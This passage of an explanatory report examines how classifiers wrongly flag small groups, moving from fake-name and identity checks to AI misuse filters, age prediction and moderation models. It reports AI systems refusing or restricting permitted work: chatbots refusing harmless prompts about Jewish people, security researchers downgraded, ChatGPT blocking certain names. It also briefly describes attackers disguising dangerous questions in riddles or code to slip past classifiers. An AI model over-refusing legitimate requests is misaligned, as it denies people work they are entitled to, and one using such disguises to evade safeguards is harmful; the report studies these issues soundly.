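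The range is the product's overall rate plus or minus this margin, and the study calls a product inequitable if any group's rate falls outside it.

A group whose rate falls inside the range may still be treated worse. Badger could have rejected one group more than three times as often as another without failing the test. Small groups make the range wider, because their rates vary most between random samples. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and for three more products (Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger) this group's rate was close to the upper limit. A larger sample might have shown that some of those differences were real too.

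### The people who answered "Other"

Participants could also give their gender as "Other", but Fatima and colleagues did not analyse these results because too few people chose that answer. The study doesn't give the number, so suppose it was 20, or 0.5% of the sample. At Dingo's overall rate of 15.8%, random sampling alone would move the rate in a group of 20 by about 18 percentage points or more in 2.5% of the rounds. Because the same margin applies to every group, analysing this group would have widened Dingo's margin from 5.5 points to at least 18. The high rates for Black participants and people with dark skin would probably have fallen within that wider margin.

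Leaving out the small group therefore made sense statistically, but it meant the study couldn't measure how the products treated these people. The results include transgender participants who answered "male" or "female", but nobody can separate them from everyone else who gave those answers. Rarity can make a classifier more likely to flag members of any legitimate group, and it also makes those errors harder to detect.

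### How many people does it take?

Suppose a site tests its name filter on 30 people with mononyms and flags none of them. The true false positive rate could still be 9%. At that rate, each person has a 91% chance of passing, and the chance that all 30 pass is 0.91^30, or about 6%, which is too high to rule out a 9% rate by the usual 5% standard.

Comparing two groups takes more people. A common formula for the number needed in each group is

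n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two groups' true error rates and m is their average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does. The last column of the table shows how many people a researcher would have to sample at random to get enough members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population.

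| Error rates to tell apart | People needed in each group | People to draw at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 40 | 8,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 87,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 464,000 |
| 0.6% and 0.75% | 47,000 | 9.4 million |

The first row is only rough, because 40 people with a 1% error rate would produce hardly any errors. But it does show that a fairly small test can find a drastic failure. A platform that rejected a fifth of the people with a certain kind of name could discover this by testing a few dozen of them.

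An operator that already knows the majority's error rate from millions of cases needs fewer people to check whether a small group's rate is different. To tell a group's rate of 10% from a known rate of 5%, it would need about 185 members of the group instead of 435.

The last row comes from the US standard for identity proofing, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). It allows the face-match error rate for any demographic group to be at most 25% higher than the overall rate. In NIST's example, an overall false rejection rate of 0.6% gives a limit of 0.75% for each group. A tester who knew the overall rate exactly would still need about 22,000 members of a group to tell those two rates apart reliably. Independent laboratories must test the software, and the identity service must publish the results, but a test on a few hundred people could easily miss a breach of the limit.

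NIST's required categories are sex, age and skin tone, where these affect performance. A service could therefore follow the standard without testing its software on people who have transitioned. The requirements for checking documents are looser. Software may reject up to 10% of genuine documents, and there is no separate limit for any group.

### How ordinary test results hide the problem

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of honest people in a group that makes up 0.5% of honest users, and 1% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is

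0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 1% = 1.1%

Eliminating the whole disparity would lower the overall rate only to 1.0%. Among a million honest users, 1,000 of the 10,950 people flagged (9%) belong to the group, but an operator can see this only by sorting the errors by group.

The area under the curve also hides the problem. Suppose the classifier ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random honest one 95% of the time when the honest account belongs to the majority. When the honest account belongs to the small group, which makes up 0.5% of honest accounts, it does so only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The overall figure is 0.995 × 0.95 + 0.005 × 0.50, or 0.948, which still rounds to 0.95.

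Calculating the area under the ROC curve for the small group alone may not help, because the area doesn't depend on the site's threshold. If every honest member of the group scores 0.7 for suspicion and every fake one scores 0.9, the classifier ranks them perfectly and the area is 1. But a site that flags everything above 0.6 would still flag all the honest members. The operator needs the group's false positive rate at the threshold the site uses.

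Engineers often "balance" a test set by using equal numbers of abusive and honest accounts, as Freeman did at LinkedIn. That set had about 49,000 honest accounts, so a group making up 0.5% of them would have had about 245 members. The other honest accounts give the majority's error rate almost exactly, so 245 members are enough to tell a 10% error rate in the group from a 5% rate in the majority. Telling 2% from 1% would take nearly 1,000 members. Many test sets are far smaller, and in one with 500 honest accounts, the same group would have two or three members.

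A sample can also be balanced between demographic groups. GSA wanted equal numbers from five racial and ethnic groups, which made comparisons between them more reliable, but a sample balanced by race can still contain hardly anyone with a mononym. Researchers can't balance a sample for every rare category at once. Finding 435 people for each of 50 naming practices would take up to 21,750 participants.

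### The people who never came back

GSA's study could measure errors because the team had checked that the participants were genuine. A platform that blocks a new account usually doesn't find out whether its owner was honest. Most operators therefore rely on successful appeals or other corrected mistakes, as LinkedIn did for its figure of 3.3%. TSA lacked even more basic data, since it kept no national record of which passengers set off its scanners.

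Appeals are especially misleading when an operator compares groups. The rate it observes is

successful appeals as a share of honest users = false positive rate × share of wrongly flagged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Here is an invented example with two groups:

| | Majority | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Wrongly flagged people who appeal | 20% | 5% |
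| Their appeals that succeed | 90% | 50% |
| Successful appeals, as a share of honest users | 0.18% | 0.10% |

The classifier is four times as likely to flag an honest member of the small group, but the appeal figures make it look fairer to that group than to the majority. The assumptions are plausible, because people who have had trouble with official forms all their lives may expect an appeal to fail, and those whose documents show different names are more likely to lose one.

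If a site relies only on appeals, the share of flagged people who are honest can be very uncertain. Suppose it flags 1,000 people in a small group. Twenty appeal and prove that they are honest, 30 appeal and turn out to be fake, and 950 don't appeal. Between 2% and 97% of the flagged people could be honest.

Now suppose the site picks 100 of the 950 who did not appeal at random, investigates them thoroughly and finds that 30 are honest. The best estimate is that about 31% of all 1,000 were honest, with a margin of error from roughly 22% to 39%. The site learns far more from these 100 investigations than from all the appeals, provided that the investigators got the answers right.

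### Finding enough people and learning the truth about them

The most direct solution is to recruit members of the group. GSA spent nine months looking for volunteers through colleges, universities, charities, social media and word of mouth, according to its *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*. Recruiting 435 people with mononyms through community organisations would be far cheaper than contacting 87,000 people at random.

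Volunteers may not be typical. People who have had trouble with identity checks may be more eager to join, while people who distrust the agency may stay away. Fatima and colleagues included only participants who finished all five tests. Those who gave up may have found the software harder to use, so the actual false rejection rates could be higher.

Published results are also most useful when they name the product. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* reports that a GSA privacy document listed six companies taking part in the study. But the results don't link the companies to code names, so an agency that wants to avoid Dingo can learn that better products exist but not which product Dingo is. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that Marmot and Badger had both the lowest error rates and similar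 results in every group.

Names are much easier to test than faces because the person doesn't need to be present. An operator could collect a few hundred real names from each of many naming traditions, run them through its classifier and count the flags. Every name belongs to a real person, so every flag is a false positive. The operator could also score existing honest accounts twice, changing only the name. Any difference in an account's score then comes from the name.

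The quality of such a test depends on its list of names. Official records may already have shortened names or removed their accents, and a test on those cleaned-up names would miss the errors such changes cause. A list labelled "Indian names" might be mostly Hindi names, with few Tamil names that use initials, so the average for India would still hide errors on the Tamil names. The test should also begin at the sign-up form, because a form that requires a surname blocks people with mononyms however accurate the classifier is. A test of names also doesn't cover what happens later, when a reviewer asks for documents.

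An operator can measure errors across the whole process by investigating a random selection of both flagged and unflagged cases. This shows how many honest people it has flagged and how many abusers it has missed. The operator can also let a small random share of flagged accounts through and watch what they do, though this allows some extra abuse.

On the site imagined at the start, with a million accounts, a classifier flagged 8,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, 800 of which belonged to a rare category. Letting through 1% of the flagged accounts would admit about 80 fake accounts and 198 real ones. Only about eight of the real accounts would be from the rare category, too few for a useful estimate. The site would have to let through a larger share of that category's flagged accounts, which it can do only if it knows which accounts belong to the category.

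Reviewers make mistakes as well. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested how well about 800 volunteers could spot face-matching errors. In face recognition, a false positive means the software has matched two different people. The volunteers' success depended on the software and on how strictly its operator had set it, so a reviewer's verdict is not a neutral measurement of the software. NIST requires identity services to train staff who compare faces, including those who review automated failures, and to test them every year. A similar test for people who judge names could include names from traditions they don't know.

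Small operators could combine their data. If ten sites each have 45 users with mononyms, no site has enough to measure its false positive rate precisely, but together they have 450. This works best when all ten use the same classifier with the same settings. If they use different classifiers, the combined rate is an average, and low rates at nine sites can hide a high rate at the tenth.

### Searching for groups nobody has listed

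All these methods require somebody to think of the group first. Multicalibration tries to avoid this. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match reality, so that about 80% of the accounts it gives an 80% chance of being fake really are fake. It is multicalibrated if the same holds within many overlapping groups at once. For every group and every range of scores,

average of (actual outcome − score) ≈ 0

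where the outcome is 1 for a fake account and 0 for a real one.

The earlier classifier gave every account with a one-word name a 34% chance of being fake. This estimate was calibrated for these accounts as a whole, but it was off by about 33 percentage points for Indonesian users with one-word names.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Meta uses to find and correct such errors. Engineers give it features, such as age and country, but no list of groups. The tool adds the classifier's score to these features and builds decision trees to find combinations where the score is wrong. One branch might contain accounts from Indonesia with one-word names and scores between 0.3 and 0.4. The tool corrects the scores in that branch, then checks the corrected scores for new errors, since correcting some scores can make others less accurate. It stops when another round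 would no longer improve predictions on data it has set aside.

On 11 public datasets on subjects such as income, mortgages and medical visits, the tool reduced the error in the worst group by 56% on average. Counting only groups chosen in advance, the reduction was 54%, compared with 51% for a rival method that had been given the list of groups. None of the datasets concerned fake accounts.

The benchmark started from a simple model, which may have left more to correct. *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary* found that models with good overall calibration often do fairly well across groups without further correction, while poorly calibrated models and large vision and language models can benefit from it. But at Meta, the tool improved on 24 of 27 live models that already had a simpler correction. Those comparisons measured overall performance, so they don't show how much any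 minority group gained.

The tool can't find very small groups. By default, a branch must contain at least 160 cases, so finding a group that makes up 0.5% of the data takes a dataset of about 32,000. The sum of s(1 − s) over the cases in a branch, where s is the current score, must also be at least 20, and this limit matters more when abuse is rare. At a score of 34%, 90 cases meet the second limit, so the minimum of 160 still applies. At a score of 2%, meeting it takes about 1,020 cases, or a dataset of about 204,000 for the same group. These limits stop the tool from treating coincidences as patterns, so lowering them would create new errors.

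Multicalibration also depends on the same labels as other methods. If a site has wrongly recorded 80 honest people with one-word names as fakes, the tool will make the scores agree with those records. It can only find groups that the listed features describe. If no feature records name changes, the tool can't detect that the classifier treats people who have changed their names badly. It could still help an operator decide which groups to investigate by hand.

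### Whose data may a tester use?

To compare error rates, an operator has to know who belongs to which group, and some people have good reason not to disclose this. If a list of transgender users leaked, it could do more harm than the classifier does. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Gender identity is not one of the categories listed in the law, but a record of hormone treatment is health data.

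The EU relaxed its rules for bias tests in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and deleted a provision that had covered only developers of "high-risk" AI systems. The new article also covers developers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI. A social network can therefore rely on it to test a fake-account detector even if the law doesn't class that detector as high-risk.

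The processing must be "strictly necessary" for finding or correcting bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The operator must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
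- It controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else or let other parties see them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

Because this article bans sharing, ten sites probably couldn't combine their users' ethnic data in one file. Each could instead share only its totals, such as six false positives among 45 people, as long as the numbers didn't identify anyone. The ban might also make outside audits harder. GSA gave Clarkson University data without names, but a European operator would have to make sure that such data were truly anonymous.

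The duty to delete data protects people against leaks, but it makes tests harder to repeat. Engineers retrain classifiers often, and a new version may bring back an old error after the operator has deleted the data that revealed it.

Article 4a permits testing but states that it does not require it for systems outside the high-risk category. Developers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but the same amendment postponed the rules for those systems, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains. Operators can therefore often avoid measuring their error rates.

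Privacy advocates worry that companies will use bias tests as an excuse to collect sensitive data. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity test, a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text kept that test, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The rules could change again because a separate proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislative process in July, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

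The first condition affects names and faces differently. An operator can often test a name filter on a public list of names. If that is enough, Article 4a doesn't allow the operator to collect data on its users' ethnic origins as well. Photos of the same people before and after transition are much harder to replace with artificial ones, because researchers would need real photos to check whether the artificial changes were realistic.

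## Do filters against AI misuse make the same mistake?

Misuse filters, which block or restrict harmful use of an AI system, may make a similar mistake when a user's wording is unusual. A fake-account classifier judges whether a person is genuine, while a misuse filter usually judges what someone has written, so an unusual name or face shouldn't affect the result. Some newer filters, however, judge the user as well as the text.

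AI companies now use four kinds of filter.

| Filter | What counts as a sign of danger | What a flagged user meets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on requests and answers | Text that resembles, for example, instructions for a chemical weapon | A refusal |
| Account-level enforcement | Repeated flags on one account, or other breaches of the rules | A weaker model, a suspension or a ban |
| Age prediction | Habits that resemble a teenager's | A restricted version or a disabled account |
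| Access tied to proof of identity | Risky work by somebody the company hasn't approved | Standard safeguards, which refuse more |

### One query in two thousand

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has described its classifiers in the most detail. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trains the classifiers on artificial conversations based on it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model writes its answer, a simple formula called a probe scores the exchange using the model's internal activity. If the score is high, a second classifier scores the exchange too. The system refuses when the weighted average of the two scores passes a threshold.

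This design avoids one weakness of LinkedIn's name detector, which could count a single odd letter three times. The probe's score is a running average over many tokens (words or parts of words), so one alarming word is unlikely to trigger a flag by itself. Training also heavily penalised confident false alarms.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe sent it.

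The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including harmful ones, so it is neither a false positive rate nor a false discovery rate. If nearly all queries are harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, but the false discovery rate could be almost anything.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate, 0.05% of queries, with 0.38% for the first version, but the 0.38% figure is based on conversations, which can each contain many queries. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and describes the increase as not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final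 one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but testers found ways past them more often.

Even when the average is this low, a few people can be refused often. Suppose biologists send 0.5% of all queries, and the filter refuses 5% of theirs but only 0.025% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but a biologist who asks 20 questions a day would be refused about once a day, while most other users would hardly ever be refused.

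There is some sign of such a gap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no figure. The first version's engineers also checked scientific questions for false positives, but they set its thresholds using limits averaged over whole collections of prompts, such as at most 5% more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

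### Flags that add up

Security researchers have a similar problem, because testing a company's own website for security flaws involves many of the same requests as breaking into somebody else's. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains how OpenAI handled this in its programming tool Codex in April 2026. A classifier monitored each conversation and sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of hacking. After repeated flags, all of the user's requests could go to GPT-5.2 until the user cleared the flags or the restriction expired. By April, developers had reported dozens of false alarms during ordinary work.

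OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and expects them to affect only "a small portion of traffic". The guidance doesn't include a figure, and a small share of all traffic could still be a large share of security researchers' traffic.

Counting flags per account makes such differences much larger. Suppose a company restricts any account that collects three flags in a month, and every user sends 300 requests in that time. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests, about one ordinary user in 2,000 reaches three flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of a security engineer's requests, 58% of security engineers do. A 20-fold difference in how often requests are wrongly flagged becomes a more than 1,100-fold difference in how often accounts are restricted.

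This assumes that flags are independent. An ordinary user's flags probably cluster, for instance while they are writing a novel about a hacker, so the real gap would be smaller, though still far wider for accounts than for single requests.

Anthropic has published the largest figures on account bans. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The reversals equal about 0.4% of the bans and 11% of the appeals. As with Meta's figures, nobody can tell how many honest people never appealed. The total also mixes very different cases, because Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists sign-ups from unsupported countries and use by minors among the reasons for a ban.

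### Adults taken for teenagers

OpenAI began predicting the age of ChatGPT users in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, what hours the user is active, their patterns of use and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered at sign-up.

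When the company isn't confident about someone's age or has too little information, it gives them the under-18 version. That policy protects teenagers who have just joined, but it also disadvantages adults with little history. Someone with a new account is in much the same position as a person whose credit file restarts after a name change.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults soon complained of being placed in the teenage version, and that many objected more to handing over personal details to correct the company's mistake than to the extra step.

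OpenAI calls the system "not perfect" but gives no error rate on either page. The only figure in the press is for the opposite error. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. Roughly 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so it could misclassify 12 million of them.

The 12% doesn't measure how many adults the system misjudges. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the system catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Out of every 1,000 users, it would put 88 minors and 45 adults in the teenage version, so about a third of the people there would be adults. OpenAI could flag fewer adults by raising the threshold, but then more than 12% of minors would get through.

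For most of these adults, the harm is limited. They keep their accounts but lose access to some content and features, and they can prove their age with a selfie or an ID through another company, Persona. Once they pass, OpenAI stops predicting their age. A similar rule at Meta could have helped the bankruptcy lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg.

A mistake has worse consequences at Anthropic, which allows only adults to use Claude. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* states that the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, and that the owner can verify their age through a company called Yoti. The owner then has to pass a check of their face or a document, which can fail for transgender people and people with facial differences in the ways already described. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple devices, Seamus (2026) found Yoti's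 app accessible except for the step where users have to position their face.

A system that predicts age from topics and hours of activity might underestimate the age of a teacher who writes worksheets after school, or a 40-year-old studying for school exams. This is a guess, since we don't have error rates for such groups.

### Proving that you are a researcher

In 2026 OpenAI also began offering *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which lets security professionals who verify their identity do work that its classifiers might otherwise block. The programme now includes two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue doesn't carry over to Red, and it covers only a particular person or service, workspace, model and product.

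Besides checking identity, OpenAI weighs the intended use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security firm can easily show that ability, but a student or an amateur who looks for bugs at home may not be able to. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device for signing in, before they can start the identity check.

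Some genuine researchers have failed that check. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher at a large company described passing Persona's check but still being told that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. Anthropic's similar programme had accepted them at once. In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, researchers complain of losing access they already had. The posts don't show how common this is, and some of the applicants may have been ineligible for reasons they didn't know about.

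Anthropic added identity checks to Claude in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* points out that the company's policy doesn't specify what triggers a check. Users who don't know why they were checked can't easily avoid another check.

### Identity words, dialects and reclaimed slurs

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI give for these filters are not broken down by users' ethnicity, gender, dialect or occupation. The evidence on specific groups comes from outside researchers, and most of it concerns moderation models, which score text for hate or abuse. Many of these models were built for website comments. Others, called guard models, screen what people type into an AI system.

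In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers could score a comment as toxic merely because it mentioned an identity. People who write abuse tend to name the group they are attacking, so classifiers can learn to treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of abuse. Thiago Dias Oliva and co-authors later studied posts by drag performers, whose names Facebook had rejected. They found that Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged too much speech by LGBTQ people and too many replies that challenged hate.

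*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table gives each service's false positive rate on two collections of human-written text.

| Service | Longer comments (Civil Comments) | Shorter posts (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% |
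| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% |

These rates depend on the thresholds, which a website can change.

The results for some groups were much worse than the averages. On a third collection, partly written by AI, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. A website that removed everything the service flagged would have deleted nearly all of the harmless texts about Jewish people in that collection.

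Chatbots can make the same mistake without a separate filter, because their makers train them to refuse some requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall on the same test. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Other language models judged which answers were refusals, so the exact figures may be slightly off. These are also small, older models, not the ones ChatGPT users would encounter today.

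Newer models seem to react less to the identity word itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song gave four current models from Chinese companies sentences that differed only in which of seven groups they named, including women, trans people and Muslims. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but most of this gap disappeared when Wang and Song compared only sentences that existed for every group. Eight of the model's 13 false positives on Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. The test set had such sentences for only some of the groups.

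The gap in missed abuse was clearer. Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They tended to describe these sentences as personal dislike.

Reclaimed slurs are the closest parallel in moderation to a surname like Lone Hill, because a word that usually signals abuse also has a legitimate use familiar mainly to one community. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

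One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the hostile ones, so in effect it filtered for the words themselves. Its makers designed it for requests to AI systems, not social media posts, which may partly explain the result. But the other models also did badly. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang added explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. Results were worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where most models agreed with the community's judgement less often than expected by chance.

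The comparison is somewhat unfair because the annotators were told to assume the author belonged to the group, and a filter given only the post lacks that information. Still, one of the models, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, often flagged friendly uses of two of the slurs as hate, even though its own written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. Facebook misapplied its own policy to Dana Lone Hill in much the same way.

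Dialect can also trigger flags when no slur or identity word appears. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research showing that detectors of harmful content flag African American English disproportionately. One cause is that automatic quality filters remove much of this dialect from training data. It makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Models therefore have few examples to learn from, just as LinkedIn's detector would have had few Icelandic names.

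### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Willison (2024) listed five more names that caused the same error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had objected in 2023 to false stories it generated about him.

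OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. ChatGPT could write the name again within a day, according to ZME Science. Other names on the list still caused the error.

The filter was probably meant to stop ChatGPT from spreading falsehoods about a particular person, but it matched only a sequence of letters, and other people have the same name. An article in the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. ChatGPT would have failed at the whole task because of that one name. It would also have failed to give a law student an accurate summary of Jonathan Zittrain's work, because the filter blocked true statements as well as false ones.

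This is a watchlist error rather than a fake-name detector error, so it mostly affects people with common names. It is harder to fix here than on an airline's list because ordinary text rarely includes a date of birth to distinguish one David Mayer from another.

Willison noted that the names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models directly, so the block must have been in the ChatGPT app and not in the model. A better language model would therefore not have helped. Somebody needed to check who else had each name before adding it to a list.

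### How close is the likeness?

Filters against AI misuse most resemble fake-name detection when they judge the user. Age prediction can mistake an adult with unusual habits for a child, and account-level enforcement can restrict everything a person does with their account because their job is unusual. Filters that judge single requests make mistakes for some of the same reasons, but the consequences are usually milder.

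One shared cause is that a few people can shape what the software learns. Hartmann and colleagues mention a well-known collection of hateful tweets in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on it could easily learn that person's habits instead of what hate looks like in general. Anthropic's classifiers learn from artificial conversations, which reflect the company's rules and the style of the models that wrote them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that examples closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. Until then, a style missing from the artificial conversations may be as unfamiliar to these classifiers as a rare spelling was to LinkedIn's.

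Attackers adapt to both kinds of filter, and the changes made to stop them can also affect honest people. Some attackers have hidden dangerous questions in riddles or scattered them through computer code, and Anthropic has trained classifiers to block text that resembles a cipher. Someone who writes puzzles or unusual code for fun might now look suspicious, though the published results don't show how often this happens.

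However, disguising a question can also make the model's answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised hard science questions in two such ways, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Someone who replaces an odd fake name with an ordinary one loses nothing, so adaptation weakens a misuse filter less than it weakens a name filter.

A user whose question is refused can also rephrase it in seconds, an option Lone Hill didn't have with her surname. Rephrasing is a worse option for people who write in a dialect, because they would have to stop writing the way they normally do. A second attempt can also make things worse if it adds another flag to the account.

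The best defence of misuse filters is that missing a case of misuse may do far more harm than missing a fake profile. If one answer could help somebody make a biological weapon, refusing thousands of harmless questions to prevent that answer may be justified. This argument is strong for Anthropic's weapons classifiers but much weaker for a filter that removes friendly uses of a slur, where wrongful removals and missed abuse mainly affect the same community.

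A system that refuses more harmless requests does not necessarily stop more harmful ones. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the two had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata, a model made for India, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, from China, refused 0.8% and complied with 0.16%. For any one classifier, changing the threshold to refuse fewer harmless requests still lets more harmful ones through, but the gap between these two models suggests that many refusals of honest people's requests prevent no harm.

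## How can filters against AI misuse avoid this failure?

Engineers can change how a filter scores cases, which evidence it uses and what happens after it flags a case. Most of the research on these remedies concerns outlier detection and social networks, and not all of it applies to AI systems.

### Training a detector to flag groups equally

Shekhar and colleagues designed FairOD to flag the same share of each group, rank the people within a group as an ordinary detector would, and make decisions without needing to know anyone's group.

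The ranking matters because a detector can flag groups at equal rates without being accurate for every group. It could flag 5% of each group at random, or find the real offenders in one group and pick people at random in the other. Shekhar and colleagues call this "laziness".

FairOD is an autoencoder, and its training minimises the sum of three terms:

loss = α × rebuilding error + (1 − α) × correlation between score and group + γ × change in ranking

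Any autoencoder is trained to reduce the rebuilding error. The correlation, ignoring its sign, measures how closely the scores follow group membership. The last term grows when the ranking within a group differs from the ordinary detector's, especially near the top, where cases get flagged. Engineers choose α and γ to balance the three terms. Only the last two terms use the group labels, so the finished detector doesn't need the labels.

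Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on four real and two artificial datasets. On their measure of equal flagging, it did on average nine times as well as the ordinary detector and five times as well as the nearest rival. It found outliers about as well as the ordinary detector, and sometimes slightly better, because it stopped flagging honest members of the minority. When they removed the ranking term, the flag rates stayed nearly as equal but the ranking got worse.

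The test most similar to a misuse filter used 3,982 tweets, some of them abusive, with tweets in African American dialect as the minority. But the minority made up a fifth of each of the six datasets, and the method may help a rarer group less. Suppose a detector flags 20% of a minority and 1% of everyone else. The correlation between flags and group membership is 0.36 if the minority is a fifth of the data, but only 0.13 if it is 0.5%, which gives a much weaker training signal for closing the same gap.

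Shekhar and colleagues also proved that a useful detector with equal flag rates must overstate the base rate in at least one group. Here is the argument:

1. If the flag rates are equal, each group makes up the same share of flagged people as of all people.
2. The share of abusers among flagged people is therefore an average of the groups' shares, weighted by the size of each group.
3. The base rate in the whole population is an average of the groups' base rates, with the same weights.
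4. A useful detector makes the first average higher than the second, so at least one group must have a higher share of abusers among its flagged members than among all its members.

A detector is supposed to concentrate abusers among the people it flags, but training only on flagged cases can mislead. Suppose a majority of 8,000 people and a minority of 2,000 both have an abuse rate of 5%. A detector flags 10% of each group and catches 320 of the 400 abusers in the majority but only 60 of the 100 in the minority. Among flagged people, 40% of the majority and 30% of the minority are abusers. Anyone who learned from these cases alone would conclude that the majority was riskier, when in fact the detector just catches a larger share of its abusers. Even with equal flag rates, the detector also wrongly flags 7.4% of honest people in the minority, compared with 6.3% in the majority.

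An AI company that trains its next filter on conversations the current one flagged could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the company would need to also train on a random sample of conversations that the filter let through.

The correlation term would fit a misuse filter, because Shekhar and colleagues borrowed it from work on classifiers with labelled examples. But equal flag rates are a poor goal when groups ask for different things. Biologists ask about pathogens more often than other people do, and some of those questions may deserve a closer look. A company that knows which training examples are harmless could apply the term only to those, which would bring the groups' false positive rates closer together rather than their overall flag rates. It could also write harmless examples in several dialects without recording any user's ethnicity. These suggestions are untested.

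If retraining is impractical, engineers can adjust the scores afterwards. *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that combines the scores of several detectors and adjusts each detector's weight so that the groups' average scores move closer together. One setting controls the trade-off between fairness and detection.

### Comparing people with their own group

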